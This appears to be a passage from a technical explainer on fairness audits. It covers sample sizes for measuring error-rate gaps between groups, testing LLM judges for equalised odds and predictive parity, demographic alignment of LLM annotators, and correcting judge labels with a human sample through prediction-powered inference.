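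If one comment in ten breaks the rules and the smaller group writes a tenth of all comments, raters must read about 5,000 random comments to find 50 violating ones by that group. Labelling more of the larger group's comments barely reduces the margin of error. Even with an unlimited number of them, the margin would still be 11 points because the smaller group has only 50 violating comments in the sample.

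*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) gives a more demanding example, simulating two groups with true positive rates of 95% and 90%. A fifth of the data came from the smaller group, and a fifth of each group's items were positive. An evaluator needed at least 96,000 labels to have a 95% chance of measuring the five-point gap to within one point. Only 3,840 of those labels would be for positive items from the smaller group, but these items account for most of the uncertainty.

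An evaluator who only wants to detect a gap needs fewer labels. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to choose the number of labels in advance, including when the groups differ in size. By the standard formula, about 290 positive items in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the true positive rate from 80% to 70%. Detecting a drop to 75% with the same probability takes about 1,090.

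Adding groups further increases the number of labels needed. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves that testing for a largest gap of size ε requires a number of labels at least proportional to the number of groups divided by ε². The paper proposes a different metric that needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee.

The margin formula also breaks down in very small groups. If a filter catches all ten of a group's violating comments, the formula gives that group's true positive rate a margin of zero. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use the ordinary formula only when there are at least 30 cases of every outcome. Otherwise they first treat all possible rates as equally likely, then update on the counts, draw many plausible rates and report the middle 95% of the resulting gaps between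 groups. For the filter above, the same approach gives a true positive rate between 72% and nearly 100%.

Ferrara and colleagues mainly test demographic parity, and they calculate when a group is too small to test. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals before their test finds discrimination. If it refuses 90%, a group of 34 is too small even if every member was refused. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) gives another kind of interval, based on a limit on how far a sample average can be from the true one. This interval can be used for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, and it widens as the smaller group's share of the data falls.

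### Choosing which items to label

An evaluator with a fixed budget can do better than labelling comments at random. The simplest improvement is to label equal numbers from each group. Another is to label more of the comments that the filter scored highly, since more of them are violations. The evaluator must then weight the results. If raters label every comment that scores above 0.2 and one in ten of the rest, each low-scoring comment has to count ten times. Without the weights, the estimate would leave out most of the violations that the filter missed, and the filter's true positive rate would look too high.

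*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias with Limited Annotations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) addresses the opposite shortage, in which every item has an outcome label but hardly any have a record of the person's group. The method uses a second classifier to guess the missing groups, then finds the combination of group and outcome on which the model is least accurate. An expert then identifies the group for the item least like any already annotated. This is a good way to choose data for retraining a model to be fairer, but an evaluator could not estimate error rates directly from such a sample.

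*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reduces the number of queries to the model under test by choosing, after each batch of answers, the inputs likely to be most informative about the gap in AUC between groups. The paper tests this method on a hate-speech classifier with a deliberately inserted gap of 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini guessing people's professions from their biographies, where the gap was at most about 0.045. When the auditor required a precise estimate, ordinary methods such as sampling equally from each group gave results that varied widely from run to run. The method does not reduce the cost of labels, because computing an AUC still requires a correct answer for every item.

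### Testing the judge as a classifier

An automatic judge that labels comments as violating or harmless is a classifier, so an evaluator can test it for equalised odds using human labels as the reference.

Bhargava and colleagues published enough detail to compare error rates across groups for Claude Opus 4.8, the judge that classified replies about their paired candidates. It recognised 229 of the 232 replies that a researcher said favoured the privileged candidate, and all 73 that favoured the marginalised one. Its false positive rates were 0.6% and 0.8%, respectively. These results show no sign of bias in either direction, although 73 out of 73 is compatible with a true rate of 95%. The researcher who supplied the human labels also knew what the study hoped to find.

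A judge can satisfy equalised odds exactly and still be unsafe for measuring another system's fairness. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violating comments and wrongly marks 10% of harmless ones as violating, in both groups. The evaluator uses its labels to test a comment filter that has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. The filter's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

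| Per 1,000 comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating, according to people | 300 | 100 |
| Marked violating by the judge | 270 + 70 wrongly | 90 + 90 wrongly |
| Judge's precision | 79% | 50% |
| Of those, flagged by the filter | 216 + 7 | 72 + 9 |
| **Filter's true positive rate, judge's labels** | **66%** | **45%** |
| **Filter's true positive rate, human labels** | **80%** | **80%** |

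The judge's labels create a false gap of about 20 points because half of the comments it marks violating in group B are harmless, and the filter rightly leaves most of those alone. An evaluator therefore has to check the judge for predictive parity, meaning that its positive labels are equally reliable in each group, and so are its negative labels. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect judge with equal error rates across groups can't also have equal precision when the base rates differ.

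### Whose labels a judge reproduces

When raters disagree, as they did about chatbot safety, an automatic judge can match one group's ratings better than another's. Several studies have tested whether judges do this, and their results conflict.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human ratings from POPQUORN, a dataset in which a broad sample of Americans rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of emails on five-point scales. The models' ratings were further from Black raters' than from White raters', by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and about 0.15 on politeness. Gender made no clear difference. However, an earlier study by Sun and colleagues on the same dataset found that models agreed best with White raters and with women, and one by Santy and colleagues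 on other data found the closest match with Asian Americans.

In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets with 219,359 human labels. The only difference that held in all five was that the models matched White raters more closely than Black raters. Gaps between men and women and between White and Hispanic raters changed direction from one dataset to another.

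Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested three models on four tasks and concluded that under-representing particular groups was not a substantial concern. The models agreed more with White raters on POPQUORN's two tasks and with non-White raters on a toxicity task, but the estimated probability of agreeing with any group was always between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human raters predicted the models' agreement with them far better than demographics did.

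The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Alipour and colleagues also modelled individual labels, and their coefficients imply that if a model matches a White rater's label 60% of the time, it matches a Black rater's about 58% of the time. Adjusting for how hard the comment was, how strict the rater was and how much the rater's group agreed with each other lowers the second figure to about 57%. The gap is consistent but small, and well within Brown and colleagues' range.

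How each team grouped the raters also matters. Brown and colleagues put everyone who was not White into one category, so a good match with Asian raters could offset a poor match with Black raters. The make-up of the shared toxicity dataset is also unclear. By Brown and colleagues' counts, 28% of its raters are White, while Alipour and colleagues report 62%, presumably because the teams filtered the data differently.

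Some measures of agreement are also biased towards whichever group has more raters. POPQUORN has about eight ratings per comment, typically six or seven from White raters and one from a Black rater. If each rating were the comment's true severity plus personal noise that varied as much as severity does, a judge that always gave the true severity would have a correlation of 0.93 with the average of six raters and 0.71 with a single rater. It would appear to agree more with White raters even though it favoured neither group. This can't explain the whole difference between White and Black raters, because Schäfer and colleagues still found a difference when they compared the models with individual raters.

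The largest of these studies, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, September 2026), tested 23 open-weight models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. It compared each model's probabilities for the five possible answers with the distribution of each rater group's answers, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. The models matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women equally well. The average similarity gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and 0.047 for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. A gap of 0.089 is like moving a third of the probability one step along the scale. The gaps shrank but mostly remained when the researchers equalised the number of raters per comment.

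All of these studies compare groups of raters. To find out whether a judge is harsher on comments written by one group, an evaluator has to compare the judge's errors across author groups, as in the example of groups A and B.

### Asking a judge to answer as a group

If a judge agrees more with some raters than others, an evaluator might tell it to answer as a member of another group. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on every model. The instruction improved base models' match with every group. For instruction-tuned models, which evaluators normally use, it improved the match with White raters and men but worsened it with Black and Asian raters and women. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women.

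The reason is clearer from how far the instruction moved the judges' offensiveness ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real raters' difference from the overall average | Shift in instruction-tuned judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women in the data rated comments almost the same as the average person did, but a judge told to answer as a woman rated them as more offensive. When the judges were told to answer as Black raters, their ratings shifted in the right direction but about 50% too far. On politeness, the instruction sometimes helped, mainly because the judges had been rating emails as much less polite than people did and the instruction raised their ratings. Only five of the eleven profiles shifted the judges' ratings in the direction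 that the real group differed from the average.

Other studies have also found that giving models demographic personas is unreliable. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* that raters' demographics explained only about 8% of the variation in labels for sexist tweets, and that such personas often failed to improve models' labels and sometimes made them worse. Schäfer and colleagues gave models irrelevant details, such as a house number and a star sign, which shifted some ratings more than demographic details did, though without a consistent pattern.

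### When the human labels are unreliable

An automatic judge can look excellent because the human labels are poor. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied software that rates the quality of mathematics teaching from transcripts of American primary-school lessons. School districts use such ratings to evaluate teachers. The human labels came from 63 raters with a background in mathematics, who had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards consistent. They still agreed poorly, and the correlation between two raters was only 0.27 on how well a teacher explains.

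Hardy trained a family of small language models on these labels and compared them with GPT models given only instructions. The trained models' correlation with a human rater was 0.46 on the same item, and they exceeded the human figure on all 13 items of the rubric. By the usual standards they were better than people at the task, but a model trained on many raters' labels can predict the average rater, and the average correlates better with any one rater than a second rater does, as the example of the perfect judge showed. If the raters share a bias, reproducing it raises the model's correlation with them.

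Hardy then measured how much of the variation in each set of ratings reflected lasting differences between teachers. For ratings of explanations, the share was 15% for the human raters and zero for the trained models. The models had probably learned ways of talking that correlate with high scores but have little to do with how well a teacher explains.

To check for racial bias, Hardy used all of each lesson's ratings to estimate its true score, along with how severe each rater was. This is close to the signal detection method that Facebook used on its reviewers. A fair rater should be equally severe with Black and White teachers whose lessons have the same true score. This is the idea behind equalised odds, with an estimated score as the reference label. Ratings were more severe for Black teachers by an average of 0.62 on a standardised scale. On one item that even the experts could not apply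 consistently, every trained model was biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for that item had the top score, so the models had few examples of good teaching to learn from.

Automatic ratings can still be useful despite these faults. Hardy estimated that, for some items, one administrator who observed two lessons with help from several trained models would get ratings as dependable as those of two administrators who each observed five. Adding the GPT models would have made the ratings less reliable than those from people alone.

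### Correcting automatic labels with a human sample

If people label a small random sample of the items that a judge has labelled, the evaluator can measure the judge's errors and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this for any machine-learning system. To estimate an average, such as the share of comments that are harmless, the evaluator computes

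estimate = (judge's average over N items) − (average of judge − human over n items)

where the N items have only the judge's labels and the n items have both. The second term is the rectifier. If the judge calls 66% of comments harmless, and in the human sample its figure is 4 points lower than the raters', the estimate is 70%. The 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √( variance of (judge − human) / n + variance of judge / N )

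When N is in the thousands, the second part is close to zero, and the margin depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary. The calculation makes no assumption about how the judge works, but the human-rated items must be a random sample from the same population as the other items, and the judge must not have learned from their labels.

A false positive rate is a ratio of two averages, so both need correcting. Suppose the filter's actual false positive rate is again 10% in both groups, and the judge labels 10,000 comments from each. In group A, the judge wrongly labels 4% of all comments as violating, and the filter has flagged three quarters of those. This might happen if both systems misread the same dialect. In group B, the judge makes no mistakes. People also label 500 comments from each group, and for simplicity these samples match the full data exactly.

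| Share of the group's comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and flagged, according to the judge | 4% | 9% |
| Harmless, according to the judge | 66% | 90% |
| **False positive rate from the judge alone** | **6.1%** | **10.0%** |
| Correction to "harmless and flagged" | +3 points | 0 |
| Correction to "harmless" | +4 points | 0 |
| **False positive rate, each group corrected separately** | **7 / 70 = 10%** | **9 / 90 = 10%** |
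| **False positive rate, one correction for both groups** | **5.5 / 68 = 8.1%** | **10.5 / 92 = 11.4%** |

The judge alone gives group A a false positive rate of 6.1%, with a margin of error of only 0.6 points. This estimate is wrong despite its small margin, and it suggests that the filter is more lenient towards group A. The corrected rate is 10%, with a margin of 2.0 points. The 500 human labels alone would have given a margin of 3.1 points, and reaching 2.0 points that way would have taken about 1,230 labels.

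The last row shows why each group needs its own correction. Pooling the two human samples gives the judge's average error across all comments, which is half the correction group A needs and more than group B needs. The pooled correction gives the right overall result but leaves a gap of more than three points between the groups. In a comparison of plain averages, such as the share of each group's comments that are harmless, the same correction to both groups would cancel out and leave the judge's bias in the gap unchanged.

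A judge's errors can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Suppose 10% of comments are violating and the judge is 88% accurate, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. The judge's errors then have a variance of 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, chosen from the data, that reduces the judge's influence when it is inaccurate. The weight can differ between groups, so a judge can improve one group's estimate without making another's worse.

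Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, applied the method to groups of raters. They estimated how offensive each age group found a set of comments, using GPT-5.2's labels and 200 human labels per trial. Without correction, the intervals contained the group's actual average in a mean of 12% of trials. Telling GPT-5.2 to answer as a member of the group raised this mean only to 13%, and the figure for people aged 35 to 49 was zero. With correction, the figure was 95%.

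They also tried directing more human labels to the groups on which the model seemed least accurate. Raters over 50 were allocated about 26 labels per trial instead of 22, and the average error for that group fell from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, so this is worth doing only if the evaluator cares most about the group for which the judge is least accurate.

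*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) has people check the items on which the judge's errors are likely to vary most, and lets the evaluator stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. This took 10.4% fewer human labels than checking items at random. Checking the items on which several judges disagreed did markedly worse than checking at random. One likely reason is that it misses items that all the judges misread in the same way.

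### Where human labels are still needed

The correction works only if the human sample from each group contains enough of the judge's mistakes to measure. In the example, 500 labels from group A contain about 20 mistakes, but 50 labels would contain only about two. The smallest groups therefore still need the most labelling relative to their size. In Mehrotra and colleagues' politeness data, a random sample of 200 contained only nine ratings by people over 50.

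A model may sometimes estimate a group's opinion more accurately than people do. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares the two by expected squared error, which is the square of the systematic error plus the variance from random error. Suppose 40% of a group would call a reply unsafe. Five randomly chosen members give an estimate with no systematic error but an expected squared error of 0.24 / 5, or 0.048. A model that is consistently 10 percentage points off and has a small random error might have an expected squared error of 0.02, making it more accurate than five raters but less accurate than 13. According to the paper, models are likely to do best on large, varied groups, while people are likely to remain preferable for close-knit groups that a model has little information about or stereotypes.

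That comparison concerns a single reply. A fairness gap is an average over hundreds or thousands of items, so random errors mostly cancel but a systematic error of 10 points remains. Five raters per item are therefore better than the model, provided they are a fair sample of the group.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that none of 49 medical studies using automatic judges had tested whether the judge was equally accurate across patients' race, gender or income. In 36 of the studies, the judge came from the GPT family. If the system being evaluated comes from the same family, it may make the same mistakes as the judge, and the evaluation would miss them.

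Calibrating an automatic judge doesn't remove the need for human raters. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) reduces a judge's systematic biases by adjusting it to human preferences, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the human data. Collecting more of the judge's own labels won't show how it treats those groups.
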